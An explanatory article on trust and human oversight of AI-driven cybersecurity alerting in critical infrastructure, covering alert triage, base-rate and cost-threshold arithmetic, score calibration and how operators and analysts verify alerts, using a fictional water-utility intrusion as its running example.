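# Trust and human oversight of AI-driven security decisions in critical infrastructure

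## What is an AI-driven security decision in critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would endanger public safety or essential services, such as electricity, water, transport and health care. The companies that run these systems increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch their computers for intruders. AI software learns patterns from data, whereas older tools follow rules that a person wrote. An AI-driven security decision is any choice about a possible cyberattack that AI makes or shapes. These choices range from minor ones, such as dropping one alert from a queue of thousands, to drastic ones, such as cutting a pumping station off from the network.

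Infrastructure companies have to protect both office IT, which handles email, billing and documents, and operational technology (OT), which monitors or controls physical equipment. OT includes industrial control systems (ICS), which are the controllers, sensors, actuators and operator screens that run a process. If a security decision about an office laptop is wrong, someone usually loses a day's work, but a wrong protective action in OT can itself be dangerous.

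### One event at a water utility

Suppose that at two in the morning someone logs in to a water utility through a contractor's remote-access account, opens a session on an engineering workstation and sends a command that raises the chlorine dose at a treatment plant. The case is fictional, but this kind of entry is common. Christopher (2025) surveyed 330 people for *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, a report by the training company SANS Institute. Half of those who reported an industrial incident in the past year named unauthorised access from outside.

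The remote-access gateway logs the intruder's login, a network sensor copies the command on its way to the controller, and some minutes later a chlorine analyser downstream reads high. People decided, perhaps years ago, which of these records to keep, and no later step can recover data the utility never collected.

A detector then compares the traffic with a model of what is normal. Commands like this one, from this workstation at this hour, are rare in the training data, so the detector computes a high anomaly score. Because the score passes a threshold, the software issues an alert, a notice that something may be an attack. The software made that decision, although a person chose the threshold. Separately, the high chlorine reading may set off an alarm in the control room. An alarm concerns the physical process, and the operator who sees it will probably first suspect a faulty pump or a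 dirty sensor.

More software processes the alert before anyone reads it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on this process and divides it into four stages. Filtering removes alerts that are probably harmless. Triage tools rank the rest. Correlation joins related alerts into one incident, so that the odd login and the odd command arrive together. Language models then help people interpret the result. Filtering is the easiest stage to overlook. If contractor logins have produced many harmless alerts before, the filter may suppress this one too, and then no person makes any decision about it.

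An alert that is not filtered out goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the organisation's networks. An analyst there decides whether to close, investigate or escalate it. The analyst may start from a summary that a language-model agent wrote after retrieving the login records, so the analyst's decision is based on evidence that software selected. A sensible next step is to phone the control room. The operator can say whether anyone asked for a higher dose and whether the contractor had a job that night, and can send someone to take a water sample.

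The utility can then respond by disabling the account, blocking the connection, isolating the workstation or stopping the dosing pump. Software could do most of this within seconds if the utility let it. The utility can also put a human in the loop, so that nothing happens until a person approves.

People do most of the recovery. They restore the controller's settings, compare them with engineering records, test the water and return the plant to automatic control.

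The chain can also begin with a person. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 77% of respondents said that problems reported by users trigger a response from the SOC, compared with 78% who named automatic alerts from the system that pools an organisation's logs.

### Office networks and physical processes

Engineers usually describe the path from office to machinery with the Purdue model, a set of levels devised at Purdue University in the 1990s. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, gives examples of AI at each level. The table lists these examples alongside the share of Christopher's respondents who reported full coverage by OT-specific attack detection.

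| Level | What it contains | At the water utility | AI uses that CISA lists | Christopher's respondents with full detection coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | Business networks | Email, billing, the SOC's tools | Threat detection on combined IT and OT data; language models and agents for business work | 28% (Level 4) |
| 3.5 | Buffer zone between IT and OT | Remote-access gateway | None listed | 23% |
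| 3 | Site-wide operations | Database of past process readings | Predicting maintenance; advice to operators | 20% |
| 2 | Supervisory control | Operators' screens | Early signs of equipment trouble | 10% |
| 1 | Controllers | Controller for the dosing pump | Local anomaly detection; holding a safe state | 6% (Levels 0 and 1 together) |
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine analyser, dosing pump | Source of training data | |

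The intruder in the example enters at Level 3.5 and does the harm at Levels 1 and 0, where the fewest companies have full coverage. An AI system that uses only office and gateway data could flag the login but would have no data on the chlorine.

Security specialists aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. In an office, confidentiality often comes first, and a SOC will readily take a suspect laptop offline. In OT, availability and physical safety often come first, because the service keeps people safe. Isolating the engineering workstation may be harmless, but isolating the operators' screens leaves them unable to monitor the plant they are running, and stopping the dosing pump could send out water with too little disinfectant. Shutdown is safe for some processes and hazardous for others, and a network detector cannot determine which from traffic alone.

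Mistakes also take longer to undo. *The SANS 2025 State of ICS Security Report* (Christopher, 2025) explains that staff cannot wipe and restart a physical process as they would a computer. They have to confirm the state of each device, check the process and coordinate with safety engineers before restoring pressure, power or chemical flow. Nearly one in five of the incidents in the 2025 survey took more than a month to put right. Manual control helps for only a limited time. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 15% of respondents to SANS's 2026 industrial survey say they can run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. The 2026 respondents also reported 1.7 times as many incidents and slower detection, reversing the improvement in detection times that Christopher described a year earlier.

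### Two kinds of expert

Ndichu and colleagues describe the usual three tiers of SOC analysts. The first does triage, the second investigates incidents, and the third hunts for hidden intruders and does forensic work. An analyst can recognise a stolen account or a familiar attack tool, but may not know whether a chlorine setpoint of three milligrams per litre is routine or alarming.

The control-room operator knows the process, including which states are safe, how quickly a tank fills and which valve sticks in winter, but may never have seen an intrusion. A security analyst and an operator can therefore both see the same event as normal. The analyst may attribute a login at an odd hour to a contractor, while the operator may attribute an unusual analyser reading to instrument drift.

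Whether they talk to each other depends on how the company is organised. Christopher found that 57% of respondents had either a joint SOC for IT and OT or a separate SOC for OT, and 45% said that IT security staff understand and respect the constraints of operations. The link is weaker across SOCs in general. In Crowley's survey, 16% of respondents said their SOC covers all its at-risk industrial and other "smart" devices, and 29% said it covers some. Christopher's results also suggest that involving plant-floor staff helps, since organisations that included field technicians in their exercises were about 1.7 times as likely to report being well prepared. However, this is a correlation in self-reported data, and the reason may be that well-run companies do both.

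### The kinds of AI in use

Anomaly detectors learn what normal looks like and score departures from it. Some learn from network traffic which machines normally exchange which commands, and when. Others learn from process data and can detect, for instance, that a tank is filling although its inlet pump is off. These can catch an intruder who sends well-formed commands from a legitimate workstation. Both kinds detect anomalies, which can come from a worn valve or planned maintenance as well as an attack. CISA says that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate over time, a problem known as drift.

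Classifiers that filter or rank alerts learn from past alerts and analysts' decisions about them. The classifier gives each new alert a score, which determines the alert's place in the queue or whether it enters the queue at all. The classifier also reproduces the analysts' habits. If analysts have routinely closed alerts from one pumping station without looking at them, the classifier will learn to rank that station's alerts low.

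Language-model agents do part of the analyst's investigation. A large language model produces text in response to text, and an agent is such a model connected to tools that let it query logs, look up an address and draft a conclusion. The output reads like a colleague's report but can contain invented facts. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. It places language models mostly at Levels 4 and 5, where they might work on data exported from the plant, and predictive models at Levels 0 to 3.

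Automatic response carries out an action, such as blocking an address, when an alert meets set conditions. SOCs often use SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) tools for this, and many of their playbooks are plain rules that use no machine learning. Industry has also used automatic protection for decades, such as safety instrumented systems that shut a process down when, for example, pressure passes a limit based on the vessel's engineering. A learned model instead triggers the response based on an estimate that someone is attacking, and that estimate can be wrong in ways the plant's designers never analysed.

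### How widely companies use it

The adoption figures come from surveys that security vendors paid for, and they describe ordinary SOCs far better than they describe infrastructure.

Crowley found that 79% of 444 respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, only 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% without one. The largest groups in the sample were cybersecurity firms, banks, technology companies and government. Horizon3.ai sponsored the survey, and so did Dataminr, according to Dataminr's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026).

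Bromiley (2026) reports in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* that 78% of 536 respondents use AI in their security strategy, up from 50% a year before. The survey included only people whose organisations were using or planning to use AI, so this figure overstates adoption across the industry. The most common use was incident investigation (47%), followed by anomaly detection and automated response (39% each). The investigation figure also includes AI other than language-model agents. Bromiley gives no usage figure for classifiers that rank alerts; the closest is the 37% who said they are confident in AI's triage without human involvement. Of those using AI, 7% called their deployment fully autonomous, meaning it runs with very little oversight. Bromiley works for the security company Prophet Security, and SANS (2026) lists fourteen sponsors: Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, Datadog, Fortinet, Wiz,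 Arctic Wolf, Infoblox, Swimlane, Zenity, XBOW, Backslash, Optro and LightBeam.

There is less data for OT, and the adoption figures are lower. In Christopher's 2025 survey, 49% of respondents had detection designed for industrial systems, with or without AI. In the previous twelve months, about 13% had newly deployed or significantly expanded AI-based anomaly detection or predictive maintenance, and 12% had done so with OT-specific SOAR tools, the lowest share for any technology listed. These figures cover only one year's additions, so total use must be higher, by an unknown amount. The survey's sponsors included Acronis, Dragos (*5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security*, 2025) and OPSWAT (2025). Claroty's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) names Claroty, which sells industrial security products, as a sponsor of the 2026 edition.

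Survey results in this field vary a great deal depending on who runs the survey and who answers it. Christopher found that 22% of respondents had an industrial security incident in a year. Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack Has* (2026) reports that 58% of respondents were hit by an attack that affected operations, based on the company's own poll of 2,000 business and technology leaders. Some of that gap may be a real rise, but much of it probably comes from differences in wording and sampling. The adoption figures deserve the same caution.

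### Errors, trust and reliance

A detector can flag a harmless event as an attack (a false positive), such as a contractor working late, or judge a real attack harmless (a false negative). Real attacks are a tiny share of what a SOC examines, so false positives make up most of its daily work. In a control room, false positives are also a safety risk. CISA warns that they can distract operators and cause needless shutdowns.

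In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is behaviour, whether the person does what the system recommends. Trust and reliance can differ. An analyst with three hundred alerts to clear may follow a ranking she doubts, and an operator who trusts a detector may still be under orders to check every warning by hand. Bromiley's figures show a similar gap, with 39% using AI for anomaly detection and 29% confident in its judgement of anomalous behaviour without human involvement.

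Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See added two refinements that matter for infrastructure. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in the system's ability. Specificity is whether that trust applies to a particular function or moment or to the whole product. For example, a record of catching a hundred phishing emails is a reason to trust a tool on phishing, but not yet on chemical dosing commands.

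Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had already named the failures in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, as when an analyst closes the chlorine alert because the software ranked it low. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when operators mute a detector after a month of false positives and miss a real alert. They also described abuse, in which managers or designers automate a task without regard for the effects on the people who must work with the result. A utility that lets software isolate workstations without telling the control room would fit that description.

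Calibration needs feedback, and few teams gather it. In Bromiley's survey, 25% of practitioners track recall, the share of real attacks that the AI catches, and 17% formally track the false-positive rate. Time and cost savings are the most common measure, at 45%. A team that measures only savings may see its workload fall without learning whether attacks are getting through. Bromiley told Help Net Security in *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical* (2026) that calibration means knowing how much to doubt a given output. In Bromiley's view, classes can teach how a tool fails, but people learn how much to doubt it through practice, preferably where mistakes do little harm. Staff can seldom practice that safely in a working treatment plant.

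## How likely is an alert to be real, and when is it worth acting on?

To judge how much to doubt an alert, an analyst needs to know the detector's precision, which is the share of its alerts that turn out to be attacks. Precision depends on three numbers. The base rate, *b*, is the share of examined events that belong to an attack. Recall, *r*, is the share of those attack events that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless events that it flags.

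### The base-rate calculation

Flagged attack events make up a fraction *b* × *r* of everything the detector examines, and flagged harmless events make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two, which is a case of Bayes' theorem:

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate examines 100,000 events a day, 10 of which belong to an attack. It flags 9 of the 10 attack events and about 1,000 of the other 99,990. Precision is therefore 9 in 1,009, or about 0.9%. About 99% of the alerts are false even though the false-alarm rate is 1%, because that rate is the share of harmless events that are flagged.

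Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would rise only to 1% even if the detector caught all ten attack events. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could raise only nine false ones a day, or about one for every 11,000 harmless events. That false-alarm rate, about 0.009%, is 1/111 of the rate in the example.

Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He assumed a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day and two intrusions, each affecting one event. Even if a detector caught both intrusions, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would leave a third of the alerts false. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alerts would be real. In the published results Axelsson reviewed, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although the best came close to the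 target. This is why CISA tells infrastructure companies to compare false positives with the base rate.

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alerts a security analyst will tolerate, and relied instead on research on power stations, paper mills, steel mills and ships. Axelsson interpreted this research as showing that most operators have stopped trusting a warning device by the time half its warnings are false. The evidence probably applies better to control rooms than to the computer installations Axelsson was writing about.

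Combining evidence is a much easier way to raise precision than perfecting one detector. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability that an event is an attack divided by the probability that it is not. An alert multiplies the odds by *r*/*f*, which is 90 in the example, taking them from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 111. A second, independent signal of the same quality would raise the probability of an attack to 45%, and a third to nearly 99%. The unusual login and the unusual chlorine command at the water utility might count as two independent signals, but two detectors that both read the gateway's login record would count as little more than one.

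Roelofs and colleagues (2024) tried something similar at a company with more than 50,000 employees, training a model to combine many weak alerts. The model detected all 592 attacks with two false positives. This is one company's data, but it shows that precision below 1% is not inevitable.

### What SOCs have measured

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed count. It covers 115 million network alerts that the SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois collected between 2018 and 2022. The SOC averaged about 135,000 alerts a day in the first of two periods and 25,000 in the second, when it had better rules. Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the later alerts, leaving almost 14,000 a day for a team of nine.

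The authors sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the second period by cause:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that practitioners attribute most false positives to benign triggers. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation, such as the centre's own vulnerability scans.

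The precision of these alerts is either 0.01% or at least 27%, depending on whether a failed attempt counts as real. Someone deciding whether to isolate a machine needs the lower figure, but the higher one may be reasonable for deciding whether to block an outside address. The 0.01% is based on only three attacks, which produced 1,114 alerts, 1,101 of them from a single break-in through a misconfigured database.

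Four of the eleven successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 raised no related network alert, so a high volume of alerts does not imply high recall. The centre keeps its network unusually open for outside researchers, so its exact proportions will not hold elsewhere.

*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues, 2025) reports an even starker ratio at a commercial SOC, of roughly 700,000 alerts per incident. Over 390 days, detection rules at two client organisations produced about 30 million alerts and contributed to finding 42 incidents. The alert count overstates what analysts had to read, because it includes alerts from rules that the SOC had already switched off as too noisy. The incident count covers only cases in which at least one step of an attack had succeeded. The rules were hand-written, so the problem is not peculiar to AI. Rules that matched a general feature of malicious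 behaviour, which should catch more variants of an attack, also created significantly more needless work.

*From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in SOCs, cites reports of a few hundred to well over ten thousand alerts a day. It also cites a median of about 100 per organisation, with the largest near 1,000, and notes that no standard benchmark exists. Much of the variation probably comes from whether alerts are counted before or after filtering. *SherAgent* (2026) describes one SOC with thousands of raw alerts a day and hundreds left for people after filtering. In a sample of 596 alerts, more than half were of a kind the SOC had not seen before, so analysts had no earlier case to compare them with.

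None of these measurements comes from OT. Industrial traffic is more repetitive than office traffic, which should make false alarms rarer, but attacks are rarer too. Christopher reports that 22% of respondents had an incident in a year, which is very roughly one per company every five years. If that attack produced ten events, a detector with 90% recall would catch nine of them. For at least half of its alerts to be real, the detector could raise no more than nine false alarms in those five years while examining 100,000 events a day.

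### The threshold for acting

An alert that is unlikely to be real can still be worth acting on, because some actions do little harm and some attacks cause huge losses. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *C* the harm done by acting on a false alert, and *L* the loss prevented by acting on a real one, minus any disruption the action causes.

If the company acts, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it does nothing, its expected cost is *p* × *L*. Acting is cheaper once *p* × *L* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *C*, which happens when *p* is above

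*p\** = *C* / (*C* + *L*)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this threshold. The result depends only on the ratio of *L* to *C*, so a company need not know either figure exactly. Both can be measured in money, lost hours or injuries, but they must share a unit and a baseline. A company can easily mix baselines by counting a prevented breach as a gain when the team acts and the same breach as a loss when it does not.

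In an invented example, needlessly isolating one office workstation costs $500 in lost work, and isolating it during a real intrusion averts a $200,000 loss. The threshold is 500/200,500, or 0.25%. The alert in the earlier example, at 0.9%, is well above that, so isolating the machine is worthwhile even though the alert is almost certainly false. Suppose, with figures that are also invented, that needlessly shutting down a plant costs $2 million and shutting it down during a real intrusion averts a $20 million loss. The threshold is then 2/22, or 9.1%, and the same alert is well below it.

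The formula treats each alert as a separate decision, which can mislead. If all nine true alerts come from one intrusion, isolating a workstation for each of the day's 1,009 alerts would cost about $500,000 and avert a single loss of $200,000. Grouping related alerts into one incident before applying the threshold avoids much of this error.

### When to investigate first

Usually there is a third choice, which is to find out more. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes the medical version, in which a doctor can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat at once. Two probabilities of disease separate these choices. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives the formulas in a form that also applies to alerts.

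Let *t* be the cost of investigating, *s* the chance that an investigation confirms a real attack, and *u* the chance that it wrongly confirms a harmless event. Compared with doing nothing, investigating averts *L* in a share *s* of real attacks, but costs *t* and sometimes leads to a needless action. It pays when *p* is above

lower limit = (*u* × *C* + *t*) / (*u* × *C* + *s* × *L*)

Compared with acting at once, investigating avoids most needless actions, but it costs *t* and lets some real attacks through. It pays when *p* is below

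upper limit = ((1 − *u*) × *C* − *t*) / ((1 − *u*) × *C* + (1 − *s*) × *L*)

These formulas assume that a test has the same cost whether or not the patient is ill. With a cyberattack, delay causes no loss if the event is harmless, but possibly a large one if it is real. Suppose that after the delay the company can avert only a smaller loss, *L′*. Then *s* × *L* becomes *s* × *L′* in the lower limit, and (1 − *s*) × *L* becomes *L* − *s* × *L′* in the upper one. The table applies the revised formulas to the two cases, assuming that investigations confirm 95% of real attacks and mistake 2% of harmless events for attacks. All the figures are invented.

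| | Isolate one workstation | Shut down the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting needlessly (*C*) | $500 | $2 million |
| Loss that acting would avert (*L*) | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Threshold if nobody can investigate (*p\**) | 0.25% | 9.1% |
| Cost of investigating (*t*) | $50 | $1,000 |
| Investigate first, if delay does no harm | 0.03% to 4.2% | 0.2% to 66% |
| Investigate first, if delay forfeits a quarter of *L* | 0.04% to 0.8% | 0.3% to 25% |

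If delay does no harm, the company should investigate the 0.9% alert before acting in both cases. If a quarter of the preventable loss would occur during the delay, it should isolate the workstation before investigating, but still investigate before shutting down the plant. The faster the attack, the narrower the range in which investigating first is worthwhile. If the whole loss would occur during the delay, the choice is again between acting and doing nothing.

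Analysts' time is also limited. Investigating 1,009 alerts a day at twenty minutes each would take 336 hours, the full shifts of 42 people. In a busy SOC, investigating one alert leaves others unexamined, so *t*, the cost of an investigation, should be higher than the analyst's wages for those twenty minutes.

### Why a confidence score is not yet a probability

All of this needs a value for *p*. Many detectors display a score between 0 and 1, but it often can't be used as *p*. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes, a simple and popular classifier that tends to rank cases correctly but give scores too close to 0 or 1. Such scores can put alerts in a sensible order but cannot be compared with *p\**.

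A model's training data can also have the wrong base rate. Developers often include a far higher share of attacks than occurs on a real network, because a model learns little from ten examples. Elkan proved that this can be corrected by multiplying the model's odds by the base-rate odds in use and dividing by those in training. The correction requires that attacks look the same in training as in use, and that harmless events do too. For example, if half the training events were attacks, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. On a network where one event in 10,000 is an attack, the corrected probability is about 0.09%.

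Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the events scored 0.2 are attacks. To calibrate a model, developers take labelled events that it did not train on, group them by score, and compare each group's average score with its share of attacks. They then fit a curve that converts scores to probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never fall, which is more flexible but needs more data.

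In security, it is hard to find enough attacks to calibrate on. The supercomputing centre's later data contained only three successful attacks, and most infrastructure companies will have fewer in their OT.

### A simulation of cost-aware scores

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested what happens when a SOC ties calibrated scores to costs. "Trust signals" are the cues a tool gives about how far to believe it, such as a confidence score. They treated network records from UNSW-NB15, a public benchmark, as alerts and scored them with two common models, logistic regression and a random forest. They set the cost of a missed attack at ten times that of a needless escalation, so an alert is worth escalating when its probability of being an attack is above 1/11, or about 0.0909.

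The study compared three rules for escalating records. The baseline rule escalated any record with a raw score of at least 0.5. The "misaligned" rule, meant to represent analysts who read too much into raw confidence, required a raw score of at least 0.7. The "aligned" rule used calibrated scores and the 0.0909 threshold.

| Rule | Logistic regression: attacks missed | Harmless records escalated | Weighted cost | Random forest: attacks missed | Harmless records escalated | Weighted cost |
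|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The aligned rule cut the weighted cost by 83% and 93% against the baseline, and Chowdhury and Tanvir report that it still had the lowest cost at cost ratios from 5:1 to 20:1. It did so by escalating far more records, including around 20,000 harmless ones. Misaligned confidence is less consistently harmful than Chowdhury and Tanvir suggest, since with the random forest the 0.7 rule had a slightly lower weighted cost than the baseline.

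It is also unclear how much calibration contributed, because the scores and the threshold changed together. A low threshold alone would have caught many more attacks. The aligned rule also had a safety override that escalated uncertain records, those with calibrated scores between 0.45 and 0.55, but it cannot have changed any decision because these scores were already above the 0.0909 threshold.

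Because the benchmark contains tens of thousands of attack records, escalating events at a low threshold seems to waste little analyst time. If half its records were attacks, a calibrated score of 0.0909 would mean a probability of attack of about one in 100,000 on the network in the earlier example. A SOC that copied the threshold without recalibrating would send its analysts a very large number of harmless events.

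The main limitation is that this is a simulation, so it isn't evidence about people. No analyst saw the scores, and the "misaligned" analysts are a rule with a cut-off of 0.7. The paper includes a design for a study with 40 participants but leaves the study for future work. The result supports setting thresholds by cost, but it doesn't show whether analysts would follow the resulting advice.

### Where the calculation breaks down

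Attackers change the base rate, which the formulas treat as a fixed property of the network. At the supercomputing centre, alert volumes jumped in 2018, when a botnet (a group of hijacked computers) launched a wave of scanning, and again in 2022, when outsiders searched for a newly published software flaw. The base rate can also vary by hour. More of the centre's attacks began outside working hours than during them, though Yang and colleagues found no evidence that attackers chose those hours deliberately. A yearly average is therefore a poor guide to whether an alert about a chlorine command at two in the morning is real.

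Attackers also affect recall and false alarms. Axelsson notes that in a large US government-funded test, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors. An intruder can also trigger harmless-looking alerts until the staff stop caring. Axelsson traces a version of this idea to advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are most used to false alarms.

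Losses are hard to quantify, especially when they include illness or death, but a utility can instead work out how large the avertable loss must be to justify acting. If the probability that an alert is real is 0.9%, acting is worthwhile when the avertable loss is more than about 111 times the loss from acting needlessly. A utility may be unable to put a figure on poisoned water and still be confident that it is worse than 111 needless disconnections of a contractor's account. If reasonable estimates fall both above and below this break-even ratio, the utility cannot decide from the calculation alone.

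The threshold is higher when the shutdown itself is hazardous. Suppose it carries an expected harm *h*, whether or not the attack is real. That harm adds to the cost of acting needlessly and reduces the net loss that acting averts, so the threshold becomes (*C* + *h*) / (*C* + *L*). In the invented plant example, an expected harm of $8 million would raise it from 9.1% to 45%. If *h* is greater than *L*, the company should not shut the plant down even if it is certain that the attack is real. A smaller step, such as closing the contractor's remote session while the process keeps running, may have a threshold low enough to justify acting on a weak alert.

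## How do operators and analysts check an alert?

An investigation usually comes between a weak alert and a shutdown, and people still do most of it. Control room operators try to work out what the process is doing and why, while SOC analysts try to work out who did what on the network. Researchers have mostly studied this work through interviews and surveys, so much more of the evidence comes from practitioners' own accounts than from direct observation.

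### In the control room

In *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) investigated why plants seldom use existing AI methods to detect attacks. They interviewed 18 practitioners who protect industrial control systems, asking how their sites handle alarms now and what they thought of adopting AI.

A poster from the same project, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024), divides alarm work into three stages. Before an incident, staff set up the detection system, including deciding what should raise an alarm. During an incident, operators diagnose the alarm and coordinate a response. Afterwards, staff analyse the stored alarms and improve the rules.

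At the water utility, for instance, an engineer might write a rule that raises an alarm when chlorine stays above a limit for five minutes. When the alarm sounds at night, the operator sends a technician to the dosing room and tells the shift supervisor. A month later the engineer may notice that the alarm sounds whenever staff clean a filter, and add an exception that will also hide an attack during cleaning.

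Practitioners told Fung and colleagues that they often struggle with the work that follows detection, such as diagnosis. This is probably partly because the parts of a plant affect one another. A stuck valve changes a flow, then a tank level, then a pressure, and each may raise its own alarm, so the operator has to work back from many symptoms to one cause. A simple threshold alarm shows which reading crossed the limit, but a learned detector may not. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) points out that such a detector does not identify which sensor or actuator an attacker manipulated. A plant that installs one may therefore catch more attacks but leave its operators with more diagnosis to do. Fung and colleagues propose AI tools that help with diagnosis and improving alarm rules.

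The practitioners also described barriers to adoption. Many sites collect little data for a model to learn from, and practitioners have little trust in vendors' technology. The poster also lists technical capability and regulatory requirements as barriers. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects, in which staff can see how a model behaves before they depend on it. A pilot should give a plant a fair idea of how often the tool raises false alerts, but it is much less likely to show how many attacks the tool catches, because there will probably be no attack during the pilot. The eighteen interviews identify these barriers but don't show how common they are.

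A new detector may also add its output to a screen that operators have learned to ignore. A speaker on Chemical Processing's *Unlocking Effective Alarm Management*, a podcast for plant engineers, describes operators becoming numb to several screens of standing alarms, which stay on display for long periods. One plant lost all its steam because nobody noticed a critical alarm among 20 standing ones.

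### Why a fault and an attack can look alike

Suppose the chlorine analyser at the water utility reads high. The water may contain too much chlorine, because the dosing pump has stuck open or an intruder has raised the dose. Or the water may be fine, and the analyser has drifted or someone has forged its reading. The operator sees the same number in all four cases, and a detector that uses only process data receives the same number too. Faults are far more common than attacks, so an operator who suspects the equipment first will usually be right. But an operator who assumes a fault can miss an attack, as staff at a Saudi petrochemical plant did in 2017 when they blamed a mechanical failure for the first shutdown caused by the Triton malware.

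The operator has to find out what state the process is actually in and whether someone put it there on purpose. A field visit helps mainly with the first question. If a technician tests a water sample by hand and finds too much chlorine, the utility knows it has to protect its customers. But a stuck pump and a malicious command would produce the same sample, so the utility needs other evidence to determine the cause.

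| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Water sample tested by hand | Whether chlorine is really high | It looks the same after a fault and an attack |
| Second analyser | Whether the first reading is right | Both may share a calibration error, or report through the same compromised controller |
| Maintenance record | Whether planned work explains the change | Staff may not have logged the work, or an intruder may be using the contractor's account |
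| Log of commands to the controller | Whether someone ordered a higher dose | It shows which account gave the order, but not who was using it |
| Controller's program compared with the engineers' copy | Whether someone changed the control logic | A legitimate change that nobody filed looks like tampering |

Checking an alert against a second source helps most when an intruder would have to compromise that source separately. The operator's screen often isn't such a source. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes attacks on controllers in US water, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026, by a group that US agencies believe is affiliated with Iran. The intruders connected through the vendors' configuration software, which engineers use legitimately, and manipulated the data on operators' displays. An operator who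 checked an alert against such a display could have found nothing wrong.

Sometimes nobody can get independent evidence in time to check an alert. A practitioner quoted by SecurityWeek describes a risk assessment for a moored vessel, where staff had managed without a monitoring system for six years and felt regular inspections were enough. The group considered what they would do if a new system reported that three mooring lines were failing and a quick inspection could not confirm it. Everyone agreed they would start the emergency procedure, which could end with the crew abandoning the vessel. They had initially rated the risk of malware corrupting the system's data as low, but after this discussion they rated it highly critical.

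### Signs of compromise in industrial systems

*Frontline responders* (Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2025) examines which indicators of compromise, the observable signs of an intrusion, are useful in industrial systems. The researchers first approached ten experts for interviews or focus groups. All ten declined, for reasons such as company privacy policies, so the researchers used anonymous surveys instead.

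In the first survey, 32 academics and industry specialists chose relevant signs from a list for each of four attacks. Two were based on real events: Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and an attack on Ukraine's power grid. The others were a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a system, and a man-in-the-middle attack, in which an intruder intercepts messages between devices and may alter them.

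| Attack | Signs that respondents chose most often (out of 32) |
|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Unusual outbound traffic (28); changed control logic (25); contact with an attacker's server (25) |
| Ukraine's power grid | Unusual use of remote-access connections (28); many commands in a short time (27) |
| Denial of service | Unexpected resource use (30); unusual response size (30) |
| Man in the middle | Inconsistent message contents (21); unusual data points in alarms (19) |

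At least half the respondents chose unusual outbound traffic in every scenario, but the value of most other signs depended on the attack. This makes the results less useful for triage, because the respondents knew which attack they were looking for and an analyst with a new alert does not. Asiri and colleagues also drew the list mainly from signs used in office IT and left physical signs, such as odd pressures or temperatures, for later work.

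Thirty of the 32 respondents named the difficulty of telling attacks from ordinary activity as a security gap, 27 named incomplete knowledge of how the systems work, and 24 named not knowing where to find crucial evidence. One suggested having the process produce a second log, which staff could compare directly with the historian, the database of past process readings. If an intruder had altered only one of them, the two would not match.

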